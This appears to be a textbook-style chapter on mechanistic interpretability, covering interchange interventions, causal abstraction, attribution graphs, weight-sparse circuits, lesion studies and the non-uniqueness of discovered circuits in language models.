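An ablation can show that a behavior depends on a part. To test a more specific claim about what the part computes, researchers can compare the network with an explicit algorithm. Suppose a network has learned to add three numbers, a, b and c. We suspect that it first computes S = a + b and then S + c, and that a certain group of neurons holds S.

To test this, we run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 6, 9). We then run it on the base input again, but overwrite the group's activations with those from the source. The corresponding change in the algorithm raises S from 3 to 10 and leaves c at 3, so the network should now output 13. Researchers call this an *interchange intervention*, a form of patching in which we use an algorithm to predict the exact result.

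| What the neurons hold | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |
| a | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| a + b | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| b + c | 1 + 15 = 16 |
| a + b + c | 19 |

On ordinary inputs, all five networks would give the same correct answers, so behavior alone could not tell them apart.

A network might match the prediction by luck on one pair of inputs, so researchers repeat the test on many pairs and calculate the *interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA:

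IIA = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[ Net(baseᵢ, sourceᵢ) = Alg(baseᵢ, sourceᵢ) ]

Here Net is the network's output after the swap, Alg is the algorithm's output after the matching swap, and the bracket is 1 when they agree and 0 otherwise. If interventions on the algorithm and on the matching parts of the network always have matching effects, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network.

Even a perfect score does not show that the network has computed the sum by the point of the swap. The swap would also give 13 if the neurons held a and b separately and a later layer added them. The sum would still screen off the two separate numbers, because the output depends on them only through their sum.

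The variable may also be spread across a layer instead of occupying its own neurons. Researchers then use an *alignment map* φ, a reversible function that rewrites the layer's activations in new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates and use the inverse of φ to convert the result back to neuron activations. Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search, which trains φ so that the network's outputs after each swap match the algorithm's.

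This allows the map to perform the computation we attribute to the network. For example, a simple rotation of the adding network's raw inputs, before the network has computed anything, gives coordinates proportional to a + b and a − b. If we take a + b from the source and keep a − b from the base, then a becomes 4.5 and b becomes 5.5, and any network that adds correctly will output 13. We would get a perfect score for finding the sum, even though our choice of coordinates produced it.

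### Any algorithm, any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show how far this problem extends. They prove that if φ can be any reversible function, however complex, then any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task. Their theorem uses the type of intervention that researchers use in practice, where the swapped values come from runs on other inputs. It makes five assumptions:

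- There are at most countably many possible inputs, as with strings of text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so no information about the input is lost.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations can produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The argument relies mostly on the second and third assumptions. The second is that a layer's activations identify the input, which lets the map calculate any variable the algorithm needs. The third is that every output can be produced by some activations, so the map can turn a swapped value into activations that produce the answer the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues argue that both assumptions are reasonable for real networks, though they mention known exceptions.

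The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from data, so the researchers also trained maps of different kinds. One task was to decide whether two comparisons have the same result, (x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄). With linear maps, the third layer of their network appeared to hold the two comparisons much less clearly than earlier layers did, but this difference disappeared with non-linear maps. Even on networks with random weights, the most complex maps reached over 80% IIA on a task with only two possible answers.

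Another test used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a model should complete with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one hidden variable, which records whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. Non-linear maps aligned this algorithm perfectly with Pythia models that had random weights. They also aligned it, though less accurately, with trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters that had not learned the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map achieved near-perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) at every stage, including before training. Because the score was just as high before the network had learned anything, it is not evidence of a mechanism in the network.

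The exception was an algorithm whose hidden variable was an exact copy of x₁. Its IIA stayed near 50% even with non-linear maps, apparently because the maps were not powerful enough. The claim about "any algorithm" therefore holds for unlimited maps, but not for every map that researchers can train.

The natural defense is to restrict φ, as Geiger and colleagues had done by using only linear maps. These can rotate or reflect the activations but cannot compute something such as a product. In the experiments with Pythia-410M, the linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, as we would expect if the map were detecting something the model had learned. But this defense relies on the linear representation hypothesis. A linear map could miss a variable that the network stores nonlinearly, and the adding example shows that even a rotation can sometimes supply the result.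 In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the linear map's score was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that the map too had partly learned the task.

Two further restrictions help. The first is to test the map on new material. The learned non-linear maps failed when the test sentences contained names that were not in the training sentences, so requiring maps to generalize would have ruled them out. The second is to count the map's complexity as part of the explanation, so that the model M in the formula L(M) + L(D | M) includes φ as well as the algorithm. A two-line algorithm is not a short explanation if it needs a deep network to connect it to the activations. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case how to trade accuracy against complexity. They point out that researchers tried similar remedies for *probes*, small models that predict a property from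 activations, without agreeing on that trade-off. The compression test can't provide a single correct trade-off either, but it does give a reason to reject the most extreme maps.

### Attribution graphs

For causal abstraction, researchers need an algorithm to test. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a way to look for circuits without one. They start by replacing the model's MLP blocks with *transcoders*. An SAE rewrites a layer's activations, whereas a transcoder learns to predict an MLP block's output from its input, using a small number of active features. In their version, the cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of the MLP block at that layer and at all later ones:

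aˡ = JumpReLU(W_encˡ xˡ)

ŷˡ = W_dec^(1→l) a¹ + … + W_dec^(l→l) aˡ

Here xˡ is the residual stream at layer l, aˡ contains the features' activations, and ŷˡ approximates the MLP block's output. JumpReLU sets any activation below a threshold to zero.

The *replacement model* is the original model with transcoders in place of its MLP blocks. For a test model with 18 layers, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. The replacement model chose the same next token as the original on half of a varied set of prompts, excluding those the original got wrong or answered with high confidence. This test is demanding because errors in one layer affect all later layers, but the result also means that the replacement model is not a reliable substitute on its own.

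The researchers therefore make a *local* replacement model for each prompt. They add an error node wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLP block's:

y = ŷ + e

They also freeze the attention patterns (the shares from the induction-head formula) and the denominators the model uses to rescale its activations at their values from the original run. The local replacement model then reproduces every activation and output exactly. With these parts frozen, the effect of one feature on another is the first feature's activation times a weight, and a feature's total input is the sum of these products. An *attribution graph* maps these connections for one prompt, from the input tokens through the features to the output.

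Even short prompts can produce millions of connections, so the researchers remove those with little influence on the output. A completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features and tokens instead of errors. For one prompt that asked for an acronym, the score was 0.87 for a graph of 236 nodes, 0.70 after the graph was cut to 55, and 0.58 at 27. People then group similar features by hand and label the groups. In an early test of whether one feature would be enough, the researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes with "during", and found that no single feature was active on all twelve.

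Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used the method to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes one of their prompts, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". To test this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and turned on California features found with a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". In another test, suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for saying a capital.

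The California experiment resembles an interchange intervention on an algorithm with one hidden variable, the state. But instead of simply copying the other run's values, the researchers pushed the Texas features to negative values and chose how strongly to activate the replacements. Some replacements that were not US states had to be activated more strongly to change the answer. The graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas, so the city can also affect the answer without going through the state, although changing the state is enough to change the answer.

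Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples, which include evidence that the model plans rhymes in advance, come from these successes. The researchers say that even in these cases they explain only a small fraction of what the model does. The figure of a quarter is a subjective estimate by the people who built the method, and it applies to the prompts they chose. Even so, it is evidence against the view that features and circuits can already explain most of a language model's behavior.

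### What the error nodes measure

If features screened off all the other details of the MLP blocks, we could replace each error node's value e with its value from another input that activates the same features equally strongly, and the output would stay the same. How much the output depends on e is therefore a direct measure of how far the features fail to screen off those details.

Ameisen and colleagues measure this with a *replacement score*. They trace influence backward from the output and calculate what share of it starts at the prompt's tokens. The rest starts at error nodes, which have no inputs in the graph. In one example, a graph with cross-layer transcoders scored 0.61, so 39% of the influence came from errors. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the score was 0.37. These figures are rough because the calculation ignores the sign of each influence and so counts influences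 that cancel out. For some prompts, the graph explains almost nothing. When someone asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't explain why the model refused.

A low error share is not enough either, because a graph built with frozen attention patterns doesn't show why the model attended where it did. In Ameisen and colleagues' Aunt Sally example, the graph connects "Sally" in the text to "Sally" in the output, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word, which is the main thing the induction circuit explains. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that the model answered "B" because it attended to option B, but not how it recognized that 1945 was correct.

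The local replacement model can also behave differently from the original when researchers change its activations. One layer after a change, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over later layers. Cross-layer features may contribute to these differences. On a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, the graph from separate transcoders showed a chain of seven steps, in which similar features reinforced each other. The cross-layer graph combined these into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is much easier to read, but its causal structure is wrong if the original model uses the chain. Still, the influence of one feature on another in the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature on the second, so the graphs are a useful guide to where an intervention will matter.

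Each attribution graph applies to one prompt, whereas *Zoom In* described circuits in the network's weights, which are the same for all inputs. Ameisen and colleagues also calculated prompt-independent weights between features. Many of the largest of these weights connected unrelated features that are never active together, because superposition causes interference. Multiplying each weight by a measure of how often its two features are active together removes many such connections. But it also removes important inhibitory connections, because a feature that reliably suppresses another is rarely active at the same time as it.

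Later work has reduced some of these gaps. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic extended attribution graphs to attention in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025). A query is approximately a sum of contributions from features at one position, and a key is a sum of contributions from features at another, so their inner product is a sum over pairs of features. Researchers can then ask which pairs made the model attend to "Sally", but the description gets longer, since a hundred active features at each position give 10,000 pairs. Arora and colleagues' circuits of MLP neurons need no error nodes. According to the interpretability platform Neuronpedia, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have replicated and extended attribution graphs, so the method works outside the group that invented it. However, Barez, Wu and colleagues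 still list incompleteness among the field's open problems in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

### Matching the steps as well as the answer

A circuit can reproduce a model's outputs without computing them the same way. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* distinguishes *behavioral faithfulness*, where only the outputs have to match, from *explanatory faithfulness*, where the intermediate steps have to match as well. Explanatory faithfulness requires the state that an explanation predicts at each layer to be close to the model's actual activation there, for all the inputs in question.

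Matching a model's activations is a better standard than matching its outputs, but it is not strict enough by itself. On the prompt it was built for, the local replacement model matches the original model's activations exactly because error nodes fill in whatever is missing, but it can still respond differently when an experimenter changes a feature. The paper also requires an explanation to have the same causal structure as the model at each stage, and researchers need interventions to check this.

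On one account, an explanation must meet four conditions to count as mechanistic. It must be about the network itself, not a larger system that also uses search or other tools. It must refer to things that exist, which rules out saying that a pen fell because the aether pushed it. It must give a chain of causes without gaps, so "the cube is heavy because it is tungsten" does not qualify. Finally, it must be falsifiable. An attribution graph with important error nodes is at best an incomplete mechanistic explanation under the third condition.

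We can't directly check whether the features in an explanation exist. The paper uses a version of the no-miracles argument, which philosophers use to defend belief in things nobody can see, such as electrons. An explanation that accurately predicts the activations in each layer and the effects of interventions is probably close to the truth, because it would be a miracle if a badly wrong explanation predicted them so well.

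This argument is stronger the more surprising the success would be if the explanation were wrong. Sutter and colleagues' perfect scores on random networks were unsurprising, because they came from a flexible map trained to get high scores. Success is more impressive when researchers commit to an interpretation before the experiment. Lindsey and colleagues did this by labeling and grouping their features before measuring the effects of changing them. In some of their experiments, however, the method guaranteed that features in the layers they were changing would respond as the graph predicted. They therefore regard the effect on the model's output, such as "Sacramento", as the most important evidence.

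### Are small circuits found or made?

Researchers usually get a small circuit by cutting down a large one. The small circuit may therefore be a product of the cutting, especially since different methods can find different circuits for the same behavior and faithfulness scores are fragile. Researchers at OpenAI instead trained networks in which small circuits should form on their own.

In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero throughout training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. They trained the models on code, then looked for the smallest set of parts that could do a simple task, replacing everything else with its average activation. The resulting circuits were roughly one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary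 models that predicted text equally well.

One circuit chooses between a single and a double quotation mark to close quoted text. An early neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as a key to find the opening mark, and the second's output as a value to copy its type. As in an induction head, the keys determine where the head attends and the values determine what it copies. Ablating this small set of parts left the model unable to do the task, but it could still do the task when everything else was ablated.

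Training limited how many connections the models could have, but the models learned the circuits themselves. Nothing in the training specified a quotation-mark detector or what to do with it. Still, researchers imposed the limit, and ordinary training does not produce networks with so few connections. The experiment shows that a transformer can be organized into small circuits that people can understand, and that the circuits in these models are not small just because of how researchers cut them down. It doesn't show that ordinary transformers are organized this way. An ordinary model might do the same task by adding up thousands of weak influences, and any small circuit would then leave out much of the real mechanism.

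The restriction also makes sparse models less capable than ordinary models of the same size, and they take much more compute to train. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They reported early results from a method that connects a sparse model to an existing dense one, so that changes to a feature in the sparse model carry over to the dense model. If such connections hold up, they could provide evidence about ordinary models. But the connection is also a learned map, so it needs the same controls as an alignment map, including a test on random networks.

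### Lesions in a microprocessor

An intervention can have large, repeatable effects without revealing what a part does. Jonas and Kording demonstrated this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) by applying standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers and game consoles. Engineers know exactly how this chip works, so Jonas and Kording could check their results against the right answer.

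"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment that treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as a chip's behaviors. The experiment disabled each of the chip's 3,510 transistors in turn to test whether each game would still start. Nearly half of these lesions had no effect, and a similar number stopped all three games. But some stopped only one game, so a researcher who knew nothing about computers might wrongly conclude that certain transistors are specific to Donkey Kong.

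No transistor has the function of running Donkey Kong. Transistors form logic gates, which form larger units such as adders, and programs use these units for many purposes. A transistor in an adder might be essential to Donkey Kong only because that game uses a certain operation as it starts. The label "Donkey Kong transistor" passes a narrow intervention test because it correctly describes what happens when the transistor is disabled. But it describes the transistor at the wrong level, and it doesn't predict what will happen in a fourth game.

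The comparison with neural networks is imperfect because people designed the chip in neat layers of components, while a trained network may have no equivalent of an adder. Interpretability researchers can also do more than disable parts. They could confirm that one of the chip's units adds by swapping the numbers stored in the chip between two runs, as in the a + b example. But they would have to suspect addition first, and they would not get that idea from a list of thousands of lesion effects, however accurate.

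Hu and colleagues make a related distinction between *causal relevance* and *causal role*. A part is causally relevant if changing it changes the behavior. Its role is what it contributes, and several roles may fit the same effect. When researchers briefly silence one region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird immediately sings badly, but when they destroy the region, its song soon recovers. The short-term effect came largely from the disruption of other circuits, not from the loss of something that only this region could do. Similarly, when researchers ablate an attention head in a language model, later parts of the model may compensate for some of the loss, by an amount that varies between inputs. A head may therefore be important even if ablating it has little effect, and a large effect doesn't prove that we know the head's role.

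They also separate information that a network contains from information it uses. A probe can predict the grammatical number of a noun from a layer's activations, but later layers may ignore that information. To show that the network uses it, researchers have to change it and observe the expected change later in the network. To establish a part's role, they should state what operation the part performs and derive what should change, where, and what should stay the same. The row for a + b in the table of swaps is a prediction of this kind.

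Finally, knowing what each part does doesn't show how the parts work together. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that had to remember a planned movement for a short time. Activity in both halves of the brain predicted the movement. When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the right pattern, but when they silenced both, the activity didn't recover in time. Each side could apparently hold the plan and restore it to the other, so silencing only one side at a time would have suggested that neither was needed.

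The same reasoning suggests a stricter test of the induction circuit than ablating its heads one by one. If we ablate the previous-token head, the induction head should stop attending to "Sally" but should still be able to copy. We can then set the induction head's attention pattern by hand to make it attend to "Sally" again. If the output recovers, the previous-token head affects this prediction only through the matching step. If it doesn't, the previous-token head must also affect the answer in some way that the three-step description leaves out.

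## Different circuits for the same behavior in one model

Two different circuits in the same network can both pass every test in the last section. For example, the function XOR outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. A network could compute it as "at least one, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A".

| A | B | A or B | A and B | A without B | B without A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
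| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both arrangements always give the right answer, but they compute different intermediate values, so they are different explanations of how a network does the task.

Even if we know the arrangement, it can be unclear which neuron does what. Suppose that two neurons, u and v, feed an output:

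u = max(0, A + B)

v = max(0, 2A + 2B − 1)

output = 3u − 2v

When both inputs are 0, u, v and the output are all 0. When one input is 1, all three are 1. When both inputs are 1, u is 2, v is 3 and the output is 0. Two readings of u and v fit all four combinations of inputs. If we count u as "on" above 0.5 and v as "on" above 2, then u computes "A or B" and v computes "A and B". If we put the cut-offs at 1.5 for u and 0.5 for v instead, then u computes "A and B" and v computes "A or B".

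In this case, an interchange intervention can decide between the two readings of u. We run the network on A = 1 and B = 0 but set u to 2, the value it has when both inputs are 1. If u means "or", it was already on, so the answer should still be 1. If u means "and", the answer should change to 0. The output is 3 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 4, which counts as 1 because it is above 0.5, so the result supports the "or" reading.

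Interventions can leave more than one explanation of the same behavior. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could list every possible circuit. One network computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. When the researchers ran each of its subnetworks alone, 85 reproduced the behavior perfectly. These circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, in which every neuron stood for a logic gate. The researchers then took two of the 56 XOR formulas that fit the network's depth and used interchange interventions to look for neurons that matched each formula's variables. Both formulas matched perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

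The problem got worse as the networks grew. With two neurons per hidden layer, the median network had 38 readings and the median number of perfect matches was 8. With five, the medians were 910,000 and 3,700. No network had exactly one reading. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, probably because the network had less spare capacity, but still left more than one. Preferring the sparsest circuit also left more than one.

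Some of this surplus comes from a weak test. A subnetwork that computes XOR when it runs alone may do little when the whole network runs, so its success shows what those neurons can do, not what they normally do. This objection doesn't apply to the 159 matches, which came from interventions on the whole network. A stronger objection is that XOR is far too easy for these networks. To check a larger network, Méloux and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They could not search the earlier layers, which were too big.

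### Backup heads

Redundancy often gives larger models more than one circuit for the same behavior. The best-known case is indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which a model has to find the names in a sentence like the one about Juana and Kristi, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. Kevin Wang and colleagues mapped a circuit for it in GPT-2 Small, and it has become a standard test case for methods that search for circuits. Yavuz (2026) recounts in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* that Wang's team found backup heads that take over when an experimenter ablates the heads the model normally uses. Other researchers call such compensation the "Hydra effect".

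Suppose that a main head adds 3 to the score of the correct name. A backup head adds nothing while the main head works, but adds 2.5 when the main head is ablated. Ablating the main head then lowers the score by only 0.5, so the head looks almost irrelevant, although it normally supplies all 3 points. Ablating the backup head alone changes nothing. Only ablating both heads lowers the score by the full 3 points.

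Suppose a search program removes one part at a time and accepts any loss of less than 1. It discards whichever head it tries first, the main one or the backup, and must then keep the other. Both resulting circuits produce the right name, and only the order of the search determines which one the researcher reports. In this example, the circuit with the main head is the better explanation because it describes what happens when nobody interferes with the model, while the circuit with the backup head describes what happens after the main head has been removed.

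### Faithfulness scores

Researchers often choose between circuits by their faithfulness scores, but these scores depend on how they ablate, or disable, the rest of the network. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) note in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that changing the ablation method can reverse the ranking of the programs that find circuits. They cite *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, which found the scores very sensitive to small methodological choices.

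An experiment by Yavuz shows that two ablation methods can give different results for the same neurons. A small model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered questions about capital cities by choosing between two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right option by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions also had almost no effect. These neurons had nearly the same activation on every question, typically varying by about 0.12 around a magnitude of 2.5. Later layers apparently relied on this constant signal, which was not specific to any capital. A researcher who used only zero ablation might have concluded that the neurons store facts about capitals.

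The formula for faithfulness can also distort the score. A common version compares how much the circuit and the full model respond when an altered prompt is replaced by the original one:

faithfulness = (M_circuit(original) − M(altered)) / (M_model(original) − M(altered))

Here M is the probability of the right answers minus the probability of the wrong ones, and a perfect score is 1. If the full model's response is 0.80 and the circuit's is 0.50, the score is 0.63. If the responses are 0.01 and 0.21, the score is 21, which is much further from perfect, even though the gap between circuit and model is only 0.20 instead of 0.30. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found scores this extreme on single prompts and traced them mainly to small denominators. They consider this kind of variation largely harmless because it comes from the formula,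 not from missing parts of the circuit.

### Seventy-five circuits for copying

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits that look different also work differently. They gave the model a word-copying task. The prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the model should continue with the target. Induction heads do this kind of copying, and the rule is the same whichever words the prompt contains.

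The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They took three samples of prompts for each of the five conditions and searched for a circuit for each sample in each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits. The search program, ACDC, starts with all the connections between a model's attention heads and MLP blocks. It replaces the signal on one connection at a time with the signal from an altered prompt, and permanently removes the connection if the model's output barely changes.

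They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. They also took the connections shared by all five conditions' circuits, which they call the universal core, and added the connections found in only one condition's circuit. If those extra connections were specialized for rare words, for example, they should help much more with rare words than with common ones.

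| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Share of circuit accuracy that the universal core keeps | Accuracy the extra connections add on their own band | Accuracy they add on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 71% | 0.122 | 0.099 |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 67% | 0.304 | 0.282 |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 53% | 0.450 | 0.434 |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 45% | 0.513 | 0.485 |
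| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 14% | 0.756 | 0.733 |

Circuits for different frequency bands overlapped slightly less than circuits for the same band, and the difference was statistically reliable. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this pattern "phantom specialization" because the circuits' structure suggests somewhat different mechanisms for rare and common words, but the connections outside the core helped other bands nearly as much as their own. Only 1% to 2% of these connections appeared in all three samples, and they could not do the task at all without the core.

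The universal core does worse in larger models, probably because they have more alternative routes and the search program keeps a different one each time. A looser core, made of the connections found in at least three of the five conditions, recovers at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Induction heads and heads that look at the previous token are much more common in the universal core than elsewhere. In the 1B model, the universal core includes every head that the researchers labeled an induction head. So the circuits share the copying mechanism and differ mostly in the connections around it.

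The researchers also tested the full models. They took the internal state at the last position of one prompt and inserted it into a run on another. In the models above 70M, the output followed the inserted state at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band.

The result also shows how a lenient test can hide missing connections. Many studies test a circuit while keeping all the outgoing connections of its components, including those the search removed. This made the universal core's accuracy 22 to 85 percentage points higher than keeping only the core's own connections. The difference was largest in the 1.4B model, where the core by itself got about 12% of the prompts right. The lenient test alone would have made this core look almost complete.

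To test whether these methods could detect different mechanisms in one model, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten tiny transformers on a task with two rules. One cue at the start of the prompt means "copy the word that followed this one earlier", and another means "ignore the prompt and answer from a memorized table". Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating attention heads in the later layers damaged only copying, and ablating the MLP blocks damaged only the memorized answers, so the two rules used different parts of the model. The circuits found by the search overlapped by 0.21 between rules and by 0.79 between samples of the same rule. The connections specific to one rule did not help with the other rule. The methods can therefore detect different mechanisms, at least when the difference is this large.

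A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement gave similar results, as did a check with another search method, which selected largely different connections. The main limits are that all the pretrained models come from one family and that the researchers varied only word frequency. ACDC also keeps or removes each connection for the whole prompt, so it would miss differences in where in the prompt the model uses a connection. The circuits consist of whole heads and MLP blocks, so the study can't detect specialization among features inside them.

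The claim that no specialization remains is also a little too strong. Extra connections helped their own band slightly more, by 0.016 to 0.029. The researchers attribute this to their ablation method, because the advantage disappeared when they replaced signals with zeros. But zero ablation leaves the three larger models almost unable to do the task, so there is little to compare. When the researchers used average signals instead, the advantage in those three models was larger, at 0.05 to 0.07, but too variable to be statistically significant. The evidence against a large difference between mechanisms is therefore stronger than the evidence against a small one.

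### Changing the settings instead of the words

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reports a much less reassuring result for the IOI task in GPT-2 Small. The European Union's AI Act, which requires technical documentation for high-risk systems, motivated the study. A circuit would be poor documentation if two competent analysts could obtain different circuits from the same model.

Mahale varied seven choices an analyst has to make, including the search method, the type of ablation, the altered prompts and the measure of success. All the settings came from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers are mainly responsible and how many components take part.

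The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections, and 73% of pairs led to different statements. The most common statement, from 41% of the combinations, attributes the behavior to the early layers, while the second most common, from 28%, attributes it to the late layers. Much of the variation comes from differences in circuit size, but even among circuits of the same size, 27% of pairs differ in which layers matter most, compared with 38% for random circuits matched in size. The circuits therefore contain some information about the model, but not enough for two analysts to agree reliably.

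Mahale also checked whether the circuits get the same prompts right. Two circuits can agree by chance, so the study uses Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The circuits agreed on 60% of the prompts, but their kappa was only 0.015, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Knowing that one circuit got a prompt right was therefore almost no help in predicting whether another would. Mahale presents this as an answer to phantom specialization, because interchangeable versions of one mechanism should succeed and fail on the same prompts.

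### Whether the two results conflict

The studies compared different sets of circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the search method and the ablation fixed, and in every model above 70M their circuits recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Mahale varied the method and included circuits that barely work. A third of the circuits had only ten connections, and circuits of that size were right about 51% of the time, which is close to guessing between two names. These circuits therefore cannot be interchangeable versions of a working mechanism. Some disagreement among the other circuits is also to be expected, because different altered prompts pick out different components, as with the Louvre and Italian prompts.

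These differences don't explain everything, because kappa stays below 0.05 even for the largest circuits, which are right 95% of the time. But kappa may be the wrong measure for such circuits. Two circuits that are each right on 92% of prompts and make unrelated mistakes will agree by chance on 0.92² + 0.08², or 85%, of the prompts. The same calculation with the average accuracies of Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits in the four larger models gives an expected agreement of 79% to 92%, and they observed 78% to 93%. This is only a rough estimate, but it suggests that their circuits might also have a kappa near zero.

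If so, a low kappa can't show that two circuits use different mechanisms. Circuits that are nearly always right make few mistakes, and these may depend on exactly which signals the ablation disrupts. Such circuits also agree on most inputs simply because both are usually right, so high raw agreement can't show that their mechanisms are the same. The looser core's accuracy and the broad benefit from the extra connections are better evidence for a common mechanism in the Pythia models, but Mahale's study contains no equivalent test.

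The two papers are therefore compatible. Different samples of words led to circuits that differ in unimportant ways when one reasonable method was used, but using many methods can produce circuits that differ enough to change what an analyst would conclude. Researchers could test whether these differences also hide a common mechanism by keeping the connections that most of Mahale's accurate circuits contain and checking whether this core can do the IOI task. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat the study on Pythia-160M, which would show whether the instability is specific to GPT-2 Small.

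### More stable searches

Some of the variation comes from imprecise measurement, and better methods can reduce it. Ablating every connection in turn is slow, so researchers often use EAP-IG, a faster method that estimates each connection's importance from gradients. It changes the input gradually from the altered prompt to the original, then multiplies the total change in a connection's signal by the average effect that a small change in that signal has on the output. This can assign importance to the wrong connection. Suppose a signal rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of the process, when it has no effect on the output, and stays at 1 in the second half, when a small change in it would have an effect of 2. EAP-IG gives the connection a score of 1 × (0 + 2)/2 = 1, even though the signal changed only when it had no effect on the output.

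Wu and colleagues propose a method, CEAP, that multiplies the change by the effect separately at each step. In the example, this gives 1 × 0 + 0 × 2 = 0. When they ran both methods on different samples of 1,000 prompts with the same wording pattern, the circuits from CEAP overlapped with one another about as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more.

CEAP did not remove the differences between wording patterns. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, circuits for individual prompts fell into two groups with almost no overlap. The weight-sparse models from Gao and colleagues also did not use one circuit for all patterns. Wu and colleagues conclude that researchers may never find a complete circuit for a task that people can phrase in countless ways.

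Much of their evidence consists of overlaps, however, and the copying experiments show that a small overlap does not establish different mechanisms. Wu and colleagues do report that when they used a circuit found on one sentence to encourage plural verbs in another, it encouraged singular verbs instead. More cases like this would support the conclusion better than overlaps do. They would not show non-uniqueness, though, because a model that handles two phrasings in two ways has two mechanisms, each of which could still have a single correct description.

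Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a mathematical guarantee of stability. Their procedure can use any search method. It deletes each example from the dataset with probability p, runs the search on what is left, and repeats this many times. It includes a component that appears in more than a share τ of the runs, excludes one that is absent from more than a share τ, and otherwise makes no decision. The included and excluded components then stay the same, with high statistical confidence, after any r additions, removals or replacements of examples, where

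r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, for example, r is 5. In tests on language tasks, the certified circuits had up to 80% fewer connections than ordinary ones and were at least as accurate.

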